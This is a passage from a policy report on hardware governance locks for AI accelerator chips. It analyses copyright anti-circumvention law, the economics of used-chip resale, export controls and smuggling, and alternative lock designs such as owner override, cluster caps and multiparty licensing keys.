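| Looking for security flaws in a server the researcher owns | Yes, for good-faith security research | The temporary exemption doesn't cover distributing tools |
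| Making an independent driver work with the chip | Yes, a permanent exception for compatibility between programs | The chip still rejects unsigned firmware |
| Repairing a data-centre server | Apparently none | The 2021 repair exemption covers consumer devices |
| Adding new functions to the firmware | Apparently none for servers | The Office declined to support a general exemption for modification in 2021 |

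In the 2024 review, repair groups asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, including business computer systems. The Librarian granted it only for equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food, such as the soft-serve ice-cream machines behind many of the complaints.

The same review refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. Its supporters, including the Justice Department's computer-crime section, wanted researchers to be able to bypass controls on generative AI systems to study problems such as bias. The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important, but concluded that an exemption would do little to help because the main obstacles, such as suspended accounts and companies' terms of service, didn't come from section 1201.

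Research on a governance lock could fall into a similar gap. Someone who measures how often a lock stops lawful jobs is looking for errors or unfairness, which may not count as security flaws. Section 1201 wouldn't prevent them from running a thousand jobs and counting how many are stopped, because that doesn't bypass the lock. But extracting the classifier from the firmware to find out why it stopped those jobs might well be illegal.

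The current exemptions last until October 2027. In the last two reviews, the Office invited petitions in the summer of the year before the new rules took effect, so on that timetable the next review should already be under way. Researchers who want an exemption for governance locks will struggle to get one this time, because they must show that section 1201 is causing harm or is likely to do so within three years, and nobody sells an accelerator with such a lock.

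#### Green v. Department of Justice

In 2016, Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green, hardware engineer Andrew Huang and Huang's company Alphamax sued the Justice Department to have section 1201 struck down. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting research and the speech that depends on it.

Duan (2023) argued in *Brief of Public Knowledge, the Digital Right to Repair Coalition*, a supporting brief in the case from repair groups and legal scholars, that section 1201 undermines an owner's rights to repair, exclude, use and possess. Duan also argued that the law is one-sided because it forbids software that helps owners while protecting software that works against them. A governance lock would be a clear example of the protected kind.

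The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge to the law as a whole in August 2024. In an earlier ruling, it had found that Green faced no real threat of prosecution over a planned book on security research, since the government conceded that the book wouldn't break the law. Researchers can therefore write about flaws with some confidence, but they still depend on temporary exemptions for much of their testing.

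### Thresholds, exemptions and secrecy

Supporters of locks can reply that nearly all academic research is far too small to matter to them. The Puro-2B run was ambitious for a university. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, the small pieces of text that a model reads:

6 × (2 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1.4 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations.

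That is about one six-thousandth of the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A lock that applied only above a size threshold would not restrict such work, which is what O'Gara and colleagues intend.

Chen and colleagues add some evidence that having less hardware need not ruin a researcher's career. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of all the power reported, but received 27% to 32% of the citations. However, these figures compare groups that chose projects to suit the machines they had, so they provide little evidence about a group whose machine blocks a project already under way.

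The reply is strong for most experimenters, but a threshold could still cover large shared machines. A Swiss researcher in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues mentioned a programme that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s. If a rule counted the chips in the building rather than those in each job, even a student using four chips would need a licence. A threshold would also do almost nothing to help people who write drivers or test security, because the protected firmware would be on every chip, however small the job.

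Legislators could write exemptions for affected researchers. Copyright law has had a temporary exemption for security research since 2015, and later reviews have broadened it, which shows that this approach can work. A law that required governance locks would need its own exemption, because a copyright exemption is no defence against penalties for tampering under export-control law. An exemption alone wouldn't make a chip accept a tester's code, so researchers would also need research licences, unlocked test chips or another way to run their code.

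The objection to giving testers such access is that smugglers can read their papers too, and a published flaw might let a hostile government use thousands of smuggled chips. Secrecy could delay that, but it could also leave the flaw open for years, since a government that found it independently would have no reason to tell anyone. Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper chip despite the secrecy around it.

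How long testers keep a flaw secret should depend on whether the maker can repair it. Testers commonly tell the maker first and publish after an agreed delay, often 90 days. That suits firmware, because the maker can release a corrected version and the authority can refuse to license chips that haven't installed it. But an update may not be able to fix a flaw in the circuits, and a published description could help smugglers for as long as the chips last. That is a good reason to withhold the details for longer, and to let outside testers attack the design before the factory makes the first chip.

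## Effects on resellers and the used-chip market

The university bought its server second-hand from a cloud company, through a broker. Real accelerators are often resold the same way, and a lock could make each sale riskier.

### How accelerators change hands

A cloud company that replaces its old accelerators often sells them in bulk to a broker or an IT disposal firm. That firm wipes the drives, tests the chips, replaces broken fans and power supplies, and sorts the servers by condition before reselling them. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) lists academic institutions, regional cloud companies and businesses running smaller AI models among the buyers of Nvidia's A100. Barkr, which values GPUs for lenders, also finds that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, because a card is useless to a buyer without a compatible machine.

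In October 2026 a vendor offered 9,600 A100s in 300 racks for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July, said requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Neither figure describes a completed sale, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many chips are resold. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts the resale value of GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but the company deals in used hardware and has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

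Published prices for the same chip can differ by a factor of three. In April 2026 Barkr put a used A100 at $10,000 to $15,000, while Standard Mobile Company put it at $2,800 to $4,500. The eBay listing works out at no more than about $6,200 per A100, a figure that assigns no value to the racks or the 4,200 ordinary processors in them. For the H100, Barkr gives $25,000 to $30,000, but *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, from the IT-disposal firm HOBI, gives $15,000 to $20,000.

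Some of the gap probably comes from mixing different versions of a chip, since Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Laurent (2026) also warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that the figures are asking prices and sellers' indicative ranges, which don't establish a price for the whole market. Stoa, a trading venue, says on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*, that buyers and sellers rely on private quotes and out-of-date lists. Stoa hopes to sell them an alternative, but the spread of prices suggests that its description is accurate.

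Barkr's resale index reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its July 2024 level. The price tracker Silicon Data found that by September, Nvidia's newer B200 was selling for 58% more than at its launch about a year earlier, and the H100 was still worth more than half its original price after four years (MPAK, 2026, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*). Silicon Data's founder also runs Compute Exchange, so these figures aren't from a neutral party. But high prices are plausible because, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

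Over a longer period, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* predicts the opposite, because a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the resale price of the previous one. During a shortage, a buyer may accept a locked chip with doubtful paperwork because nothing else is available, but during a glut the same buyer would choose another chip, and the locked one might not sell at all.

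### What an uncertain licence costs

Suppose a broker offers the university one more accelerator, and the university can use it only if the licensing authority approves the new owner. The most the university should pay, if it cares only about the average outcome, is

E = qV + (1 − q)S − t

Here q is the chance of getting a new licence, V is what the chip would be worth without a lock, S is its scrap value, and t is the cost of the transfer, including staff time and fees. If V is $15,000, S is $1,000, q is 0.9 and t is $300:

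E = 0.9 × $15,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 − $300 = $13,300.

That is $1,700, or about 11%, less than the same chip without a lock. The risk of refusal accounts for $1,400 of the loss and the transfer cost for the other $300. The result depends heavily on how well the authority does its job:

| Case | V | S | q | t | E | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $15,000 | $1,000 | 0.9 | $300 | $13,300 | 11% |
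| Fast and reliable authority | $15,000 | $1,000 | 0.99 | $50 | $14,810 | 1% |
| Seller with incomplete records | $15,000 | $1,000 | 0.6 | $300 | $9,100 | 39% |
| Older, cheaper chip | $3,500 | $200 | 0.9 | $300 | $2,870 | 18% |

The paperwork for transferring a chip costs the same whether the chip is cheap or expensive, so it takes a larger share of an older chip's value. This would hurt universities and small firms most, because they tend to buy older chips.

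The formula leaves out delay. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, a chip that waits 30 days for its licence loses up to $1,800 worth of work, which is more than the cost of the refusal risk in the first case. The formula also treats each chip separately, although buyers prefer whole servers. The authority would probably approve or refuse a server's chips together, because they would share one set of documents. If it instead decided on each of eight chips independently, with a 90% chance of approval each time, the chance of getting all eight would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

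#### Licences that don't follow the chip

In the basic version of Petrie's firmware design, switching a chip off for delivery would erase any licensed time the seller had left on it. The seller might pass on one unused licence for the chip. That licence would last a few weeks, after which the buyer would need the authority's approval.

Locks would also affect lenders. Barkr reports that the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its H100s as security. A lender that seizes chips usually wants to sell them quickly, so it would lend less against chips that the next owner might not be able to run. A lock could therefore raise borrowing costs even for a cloud company that never sells its chips.

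#### Locks that the buyer can't see

Buyers can't tell by looking at a locked accelerator whether the authority will license it again, just as they can't tell from the outside of an AMD processor whether a server maker has tied it to that maker's boards. Suppose 100 accelerators are for sale, each worth $15,000 if the authority will license it and $1,000 if it won't. The authority will refuse to license ten of them, and only the sellers know which ten. Buyers will pay the average value, which is $13,600 before transfer costs. This is less than a licensable chip is worth, so some owners of licensable chips will keep them. If 30 of those 90 chips leave the market, the average falls to $13,000, which gives the remaining owners more reason not to sell. The economist George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars in 1970.

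A public page where buyers could check whether a chip is locked by entering its serial number would prevent most of the problem. Apple had a page like this for its anti-theft lock but took it down in January 2017 without explanation. Press reports suggested people had been using it to find valid serial numbers for unlocking stolen phones. A page for accelerators could attract smugglers for the same reason, although a chip that proves its identity with a secret key would be much harder to imitate.

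#### How long the authority would have to last

Buyers also have to guess whether the authority will still be issuing licences years later, because chips can stay in commercial use for longer than many government programmes last. CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

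Even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose a $15,000 chip has five years of useful life left, each worth $3,000, and there is a 3% chance at the start of each year that licences stop for good. Ignoring scrap value, the chip is then worth

$3,000 × (0.97 + 0.97² + 0.97³ + 0.97⁴ + 0.97⁵) ≈ $13,700.

The buyer would take about 9% off the price for this alone, on top of any doubt about getting the first licence.

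### Working phones that recyclers scrapped

Apple's Activation Lock is the best-documented example of a lock interfering with resale. Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains that an iPhone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server during setup and can't continue without a valid one. If the phone is locked, it prompts for the account details of the person who turned the lock on. The next owner therefore needs help from the previous one, who may have forgotten the password or be impossible to find.

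The most widely quoted figures on this problem come from one phone recycler in Colorado, the Wireless Alliance. Vice's *Why Tens of Thousands of Perfectly Good, Donated iPhones Are Shredded* reports that the company collected about 6 million phones from donation boxes between 2015 and 2018. It considered 333,519 of them reusable iPhones, but 33,000 of those, about 10%, were locked and had to be stripped for parts and scrap metal. In 2018, a quarter of its reusable iPhones were locked.

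Other reports give different figures for the same company. The Colorado Sun gives 66,000 locked iPhones since 2015, twice as many, perhaps because it includes phones that were too old or damaged to reuse. In iFixit's *Apple's Activation Lock Will Make It Very Difficult to Refurbish Macs*, the recycler's owner mentions throwing away 6,000 usable phones a month. That would be 72,000 a year, more than either multi-year total, so the figure must describe a recent peak or a wider group of phones.

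The recycler would also earn more if Apple unlocked the phones, and one company's donation boxes can't show how common the problem was nationally. Still, few thieves put stolen phones in a donation box, so most of the locked ones probably came from owners who forgot to turn the lock off. *Locked Out*, the report by the consumer group CoPIRG Foundation that publicised the figures, found that recyclers had no way to ask manufacturers to unlock a phone that wasn't stolen. It recommended that recyclers and manufacturers work together to check donated phones and unlock any that weren't stolen.

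If 10% of used accelerators had the same problem, q would be 0.9, as in the first example. At the recycler's 2018 rate, q would be 0.75 and the $15,000 chip would be worth $11,200 to a buyer. The rate for chips should be much lower, because a company selling a $15,000 chip has a strong reason to finish the paperwork, while somebody donating a phone gains nothing by unlocking it. But a chip's owner could only ask the authority to approve the sale, which is harder than turning off Activation Lock on a phone, a task that takes the owner a minute. If the chip's first owner had gone bankrupt, there might be nobody left to make the request.

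### When a lock or a record raises prices

Activation Lock also protects buyers and owners, because it makes stolen phones worth less. iPhone theft fell in San Francisco and New York after the lock's launch, but other crime was falling too, so a comparison with other phones is better evidence. New York's attorney general reported in June 2014 that robberies of Apple products in New York City had fallen 19% in the first five months of the year from the same period in 2013, while all robberies had fallen 10%. Robberies and thefts from the person involving Samsung phones, which had mostly lacked such a lock, rose by more than 40%. This suggests that Apple's lock reduced iPhone theft, but partly by diverting thieves to other phones.

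Bradley C (2026) argues in *Apple @ Work* that locks have also made stealing company Macs and iPads practically pointless. A company can register these devices with Apple so that they return to its control whenever somebody sets them up again. The column cites no crime statistics, but its reasoning is sound. The same registration can leave an honest refurbisher with a locked machine if the company that sold it forgets to deregister it.

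Individual locked phones are still worth stealing. Gadget Hacks' *Stolen Locked iPhones Black Market* describes an iPhone that travelled from London to Kowloon and on to Shenzhen within a week, and was still worth money when it arrived, even though it had stayed locked. In October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Locked phones keep some of their value partly because thieves can sometimes persuade the victim to remove the lock. Taylor (2026), in *ActivationLockException*, recounts how a stolen iPhone reappeared in Hong Kong and strangers then sent messages asking Taylor to remove it from Taylor's Apple account. Taylor refused, and the phone moved to Shenzhen.

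Thieves can still sell a locked phone's screen, camera and battery. Parts from a locked accelerator would bring them much less, because most of its value is in the chip and the memory packaged with it. In the worked example, the scrap value is 7% of the working value. A lock should therefore deter accelerator theft more than it deters phone theft.

#### A trusted history

Honest sellers would benefit if a lock came with a record of where each chip had been. Without that record, a careful buyer has to allow for the chance that officials will seize a used chip because it was stolen or smuggled. If that chance were 5%, a $15,000 chip would be worth $14,250. With a fast and reliable authority, the locked chip in the table is worth $14,810, so the lock would raise the price by $560 in this case.

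However, most of the gain would come from the record. If a record without any lock cut the risk of seizure to 0.5% and cost $50 to check, the chip would be worth $14,875, slightly more than the locked one. Car buyers similarly check a vehicle's ownership history, and the engine does not need a new license after each sale. The main benefit a lock adds is making a stolen or smuggled chip useless to whoever has it.

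#### The smugglers' prices

Smugglers could lose large profits if AI chips were locked. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the US price. At that price, a smuggler could make about $2.7 million or more on one server before paying for transport, false documents and bribes. If the chips needed a licence that no buyer in China could get, they would be worth little more than scrap there, and smugglers would have no reason to buy them.

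Locks that prevent smuggling would help honest buyers more than honest sellers. Legitimate sellers would no longer compete with smuggled chips, but they would also lose the demand from smugglers, who pay the most. A broker in Singapore who never breaks the law may still get a better price because someone else in the city is buying chips for customers in Shenzhen.

The smugglers' customers would probably also look for older chips without locks, much as phone thieves turned to Samsung. Something similar happened without locks after a crackdown on smuggling in 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that buyers also turned to gaming cards. If new accelerators came with locks, universities might have to compete with smugglers for the last unlocked generation.

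### Why owners can usually resell what they buy

The legal doctrine of exhaustion prevents a chip maker from using its patents and copyrights to control the used market. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to patents in 2017, in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark, and it put a microchip in each one to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the microchips, and refilled and resold the cartridges cheaply. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost.

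The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whatever conditions it had attached. Perzanowski quotes the Court's description of exhaustion as the point where patent rights "yield to the common law principle against restraints on alienation" (limits on an owner's power to sell). Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breaking their contracts, but it had no contract with the companies that refilled the cartridges. Nvidia would likewise have no contract with a university that bought its chips from a broker.

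In the 2013 copyright case *Kirtsaeng v. Wiley*, Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand, had friends and family buy cheap editions of textbooks there, then resold them in the United States. The publisher argued that a buyer's right to resell did not cover books printed abroad. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, partly because of its consequences for other goods. Perzanowski quotes the Court's concern that the owner of a foreign car might need permission from the copyright holder of every piece of software in it before selling it. Accelerators also contain software, and most advanced ones are made in Taiwan, so a ruling for the publisher could have let their makers control much of the used-chip market.

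These decisions limit which lawsuits a maker can win, but they don't require it to sell a product that works for the next owner. The Court never ordered Lexmark to remove its microchip, and the refillers still had to find a way around it. A university could likewise defeat every patent claim against its second-hand server and still be unable to run a job on it. Bypassing the lock might also break anti-circumvention law.

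Software licences can also limit the rights of people who buy used chips. Perzanowski notes that copyright law lets someone who owns a copy of a program resell it and make the copies needed to run it. But companies often say they license their software rather than sell it. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted that argument in a dispute over second-hand copies of AutoCAD, a design program. A chip maker could use similar terms to deny firmware updates to later owners, who would own the chip but not the software it needs.

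The exhaustion doctrine is even less help against a government, because a licensing authority would not rely on patents or copyrights. Legislators could still follow the reasoning behind the doctrine and let licences pass automatically to a new owner, but a court couldn't use it to strike down a statute.

### Export rules that already follow a chip

US export rules can already make it illegal to sell a used accelerator. Sending an advanced chip to some countries requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country can require one too. Another rule, General Prohibition Ten, bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item if they know that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

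Under US export rules, knowledge of a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable, and regulators can infer knowledge when a buyer deliberately avoids finding out. A broker who buys a suspiciously cheap H100 from a company with no website therefore risks liability by not asking questions. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. An owner who discovers that a chip was smuggled can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission to keep using it, but until BIS agrees, even repairing the chip may be illegal.

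For an owner who knows the chip's history, General Prohibition Ten has much the same effect as a refused licence. It doesn't apply to a buyer who had no reason to suspect anything, but a lock would stop that buyer's chip too. The rule also does little where US officials can't enforce it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month.

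The House amendment containing the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a better way to trace used chips. Under the June 2026 text that Huizenga offered, the Secretary could record where exported chips are and who uses them, verify who owns them, and demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting them. A German broker who sold the university's server to another German buyer would probably have to report the sale if the Secretary asked.

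Such a record might not help buyers much. The amendment applies an existing confidentiality rule, under which Commerce generally withholds such information unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The text doesn't require a public lookup page, so buyers could be unable to see a chip's history even when the government has it in detail. The record would also omit a chip's years inside the United States, because the Act's requirements don't apply there. If a company in Virginia retired a server and a broker exported it two years later, the record for its chips might start only at the export date.

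Resale also makes it harder to keep the record accurate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several owners. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This seems better than passing the duty from owner to owner, since one careless broker could then leave every later buyer without a reliable record. It would also give buyers one place to ask, if the body were allowed to answer them. CSET finds that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs but have serious shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked.

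The amendment's attestation option for US companies could discourage resale. A company that shreds its old chips can easily show that it kept control of them until disposal. If it sold them to a broker in Frankfurt instead, it would lose that control, and the new owner would probably need another approved mechanism, such as audits or a timed location check. If the chips are worth only a few thousand dollars each, the company may decide that selling them isn't worth the trouble.

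## Lock designs that leave owners more control, and what each costs enforcement

Owners could easily avoid repair delays, failed resales and blocked experiments if they could switch the lock off themselves. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed something similar for personal computers more than twenty years ago. An off switch would fully protect owners of AI accelerators, but it would make a lock meant to restrain them useless. Other remedies protect owners less but also weaken enforcement less.

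### Owner override

In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel and other companies were planning "trusted computing", a set of security features built into PC hardware. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, accepted that the features could make computers safer but objected to the design of one of them, remote attestation, in which a computer would sign a fingerprint of the software it was running and send it to another computer. A bank could use this to detect that a virus had altered a customer's software, but also to turn away customers with the wrong browser. Some banks already claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and attestation would have stopped customers from getting around this by disguising other browsers as Microsoft's.

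Schoen's solution, owner override, would let an owner physically at the computer send an attestation describing software other than what was running. A virus couldn't do this, so the bank could still detect changes the owner didn't know about, but not changes the owner made on purpose. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described an early version a year before, after developers of trusted computing asked how to make it mainly serve users. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), owner override would remove most of the technology's disadvantages and keep most of its security benefits.

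Owner override fully answers the owner's objection, because it prevents anyone else from using the machine to enforce a rule against its owner. A company that owned its employees' computers would hold the override, so it could still set rules for its staff. Schoen admitted that some useful applications would be lost. For example, a game company couldn't stop players from cheating on their own computers.

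An owner override on a locked accelerator might be a switch that lets the chip run without a licence. A university would use it when the licensing authority had no record of its purchase, and a smuggler would use it immediately. The chip could not distinguish between them, because both possess it and may well have paid for it. Trusted computing could exempt owners because its stated purpose was to keep intruders out, but a governance lock restricts the owner, so the same exemption would leave it with nothing to enforce.

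A weaker override could let owners switch off the lock but not hide that they had done so. Many Android phones work this way. The owner can unlock the start-up software, but the phone then reports that it is unlocked, and some banking apps refuse to run. Regulators could investigate an owner whose accelerators reported that they were unlocked, but this would achieve little in a country whose government was helping smugglers.

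Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest another voluntary arrangement, in which owners commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. During that time, even the owner couldn't remove the rules, and outsiders could check that they were in force. Schoen's objection to trusted computing applies here too. Its developers said nobody had to provide an attestation, but Schoen answered that owners would come under enormous pressure to do so. If export officials approved sales only to companies that made such commitments, companies that wanted the chips would have no real choice about making them.

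### Locks that act only on very large clusters

If a lock acted only on very large clusters, the university's repairs, resales and experiments wouldn't depend on the authority.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build such a lock. The maker could assemble chips into a fixed pod, with fast connections inside it and very slow ones to anything outside. Or each chip could check the identities of the chips it connects to and cap their number, and only a trusted body such as a regulator could change the cap. The owner of a fixed pod needs no further permission until a chip breaks, but O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken chips as an open question. A cap should make replacement easier, but the trusted body could lower it after the sale.

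Enforcement suffers if owners can train large models over slow connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses a proposal to limit communication outside a pod to less than one gigabyte a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the limit applied to the whole pod, sending one copy would take about 33 minutes. If it applied to each chip separately, a pod of 256 chips could share the work and finish in about eight seconds. Training methods that exchange results only occasionally could probably tolerate either delay. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari adds that no one has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without harming other large scientific computations.

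### Public rules instead of discretionary licences

Under discretionary licensing, an official can approve one owner and refuse another. Petrie and colleagues point out that a set of rules would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever wrote it couldn't easily target a particular owner. Fixed rules therefore answer the objection that owners are subject to someone else's discretion. They also spare owners from renewing licences, which removes a cause of delay in repairs and resales. But the authority can no longer act on facts that a chip can't detect, such as evidence that its owner is a front for a smuggler.

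Fixed rules can still be badly designed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that overly detailed rules risk false positives and compliance costs that push users towards hardware outside the system. If somebody can update the rules, owners depend on that person's restraint, and Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that people with this power would limit it themselves.

As part of their answer, they propose a baseline ruleset, a short list of permitted uses that a chip would fall back on if its licence or its full rules expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. It might always allow small clusters and specific programs that an authority had signed as safe, such as a popular AI model with its safeguards in place or a common simulation. Most chips that only ran finished models might then never need a licence. The climate scientist could run a standard simulation on any number of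 chips, but could run a newly written one only on a small cluster.

A baseline protects owners only if the authority can't easily change it. The same restriction makes loopholes hard to close and would prevent the authority from withdrawing its approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

### Softer failure and longer licences

Ansari also describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. A technician could test a repaired server at that speed, and a researcher could save results, but an hour's work would take about four days. Smugglers would gain very little, because 100,000 smuggled chips running at 1% would do the work of 1,000 and need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. At 10%, the same chips would need only about 290 days.

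A fail-open lock would let repairs, resales and research continue at normal speed. But someone would have to act on any warning the chip sent, and a smuggler could block the warning by disconnecting the chip.

Longer licences protect owners from outages, at a cost that depends on how many chips a thief gets. If somebody stole 10,000 chips with 90 days left on their licences, the chips could perform:

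10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly a third of the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold. The university's eight chips could reach only about one four-thousandth of the threshold in the same time. The authority could therefore give small owners much longer licences than large ones at little risk, provided it noticed when one buyer collected chips from many small owners.

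### Remedies for repair, resale and research

A chip maker could match the repair access in Deere's settlement with the FTC by letting anyone download its diagnostics and signed firmware. This would barely weaken enforcement if the maker kept them separate from the tools that can alter the lock.

A replacement chip would still need a licence. The authority could issue one immediately and stop renewing the licence of the chip reported as failed. A smuggler who lied about the failure would gain an extra working chip only until the old licence ran out, which is at most 29 days in the earlier example. The authority wouldn't need proof that the owner had scrapped the old chip, though it would have to watch for owners who reported failures suspiciously often.

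Resale could work similarly, with the authority continuing to license a chip after a sale unless someone had reported it stolen or officials had evidence of smuggling. In the earlier example, a fast and reliable authority added about $1,500 to what a buyer would pay for a $15,000 chip. With automatic transfer, officials couldn't check buyers before they started using their chips, so a front company could operate until officials identified it. Limiting automatic transfer to small purchases, and counting each buyer's earlier purchases toward the limit, would reduce that risk.

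The authority could license a research laboratory to run firmware that ordinary chips would reject. The maker could supply test chips that accept a different signing key, so that code signed for them wouldn't run on ordinary chips. The test chips' computing power would pose little risk, since even 1,000 of them would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The bigger risk is that attackers would learn of any flaws the laboratory found. Researchers would still need an official's approval, which a student or hobbyist without an institution might not get.

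### Checks on whoever controls the lock

Independent inspectors could read the firmware and publish its fingerprint, so owners could check that their chips were running the same version. For locks built into circuits, Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. Schoen thought cryptographic hardware particularly needed such checks, because it handles secrets and could leak them in messages that look normal.

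Publishing the lock's code for inspection would help against hidden conditions like those researchers reported finding in the Polish trains, but it can't stop an official from refusing a licence. Publication should weaken enforcement only slightly if the lock's security depends on secret keys rather than secret code. It might help attackers find mistakes in the code sooner, but it might also help people who want to fix them.

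#### Several parties holding the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, and suggests that a group of stakeholders' representatives could share it. The effect on owners depends on how many of them must sign. Suppose five bodies each hold a key. For any valid request, each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing or failing to answer, and each has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. If these events are independent, the results are:

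| Signatures needed | Chance that a valid request fails | Yearly chance that thieves can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | Almost zero |
| Any three | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Any one | Almost zero | 5% |

Requiring any three signatures works well for both owners and enforcement. But refusals may not be independent, since five allied governments could all refuse to sign for the same company. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

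#### Notice, appeal and compensation

Some protections need no change to the chip. If sellers had to disclose the lock, buyers could pay less or choose another product, but a label on the original box wouldn't help the university when it bought second-hand. Second-hand buyers would need a public serial-number lookup like the one discussed earlier.

A right of appeal is worth little if the server stays idle until the hearing. Owners would need a temporary licence during the appeal, and a deadline after which the software approved the request automatically. Dishonest owners could also use their chips while their appeals were pending.

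Compensation would give officials a reason to avoid mistakes. A wrongful 30-day stoppage would cost the university $14,400 by the earlier estimate, while a company with 10,000 chips would lose $18 million. If officials had to pay those sums, they might become too reluctant to refuse large companies but hardly more careful with universities.

### An end date

A lock could also release the chip permanently on a fixed date. The owner would have no extra protection until then, but buyers of an old chip would know how much longer they would depend on the authority.

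The chip needs a way to detect that the date has arrived, and owners could set an ordinary clock forward. A sealed clock with its own battery would be harder to tamper with but might fail. The chip could instead count the licensed work it has done and blow a fuse to retire the lock at a set total. The authority could also sign a retirement message when the factory makes the chip and leave it with an escrow agent, an independent body that would publish it on the agreed date. Petrie's security blocks would need an extra fuse to make the retirement permanent under any of these methods, because their allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts.

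Smuggled chips would unlock on the same date. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in six years, and a cluster at the frontier when the lock was new would be tiny by comparison. An end date would therefore suit a rule that applied only to the leading developers. It would poorly suit a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because the old cluster could still train any model it could before, and newer methods would probably let it train a better one.

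### If the licensing authority closes

Intel appears to have ended its chip-licensing scheme, Intel On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the scheme's software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay by usage. A permanent licence should be more likely to survive the end of the scheme than one that depends on continued billing. On Demand covered only extra functions, so the rest of the processor worked without it, whereas a fail-closed accelerator does nothing useful without a licence.

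Suppose the licensing authority loses its funding and closes on January 1, 2032. The university's eight chips date from the beginning of 2027 and have three useful years left, and each year is worth $3,000 per chip, as in the earlier resale example. The last licences run for up to 29 days. Under the dated design, the locks expire at the start of 2033.

| Design | The university's server | Approximate value lost | Smuggled chips |
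|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Stops by January 30, 2032, and stays off | $71,000, less scrap value | Also stop |
| Fail-open | Keeps running | None | Also keep running |
| Fail-closed with dated unlock | Stops by January 30, 2032, and restarts in 2033 | $23,000 | Also restart in 2033 |
| Fail-closed with a small-cluster baseline | Keeps running | None | Run only in small clusters |

With the simple fail-closed design, the university would depend on the maker releasing new firmware or another agency taking over the key. The dated design limits the loss, but the department would still be without its only server for eleven months. The small-cluster baseline seems the best of the four for the university, if the chip can reliably detect the size of its cluster. It would do much less for a company running one job on 20,000 chips.

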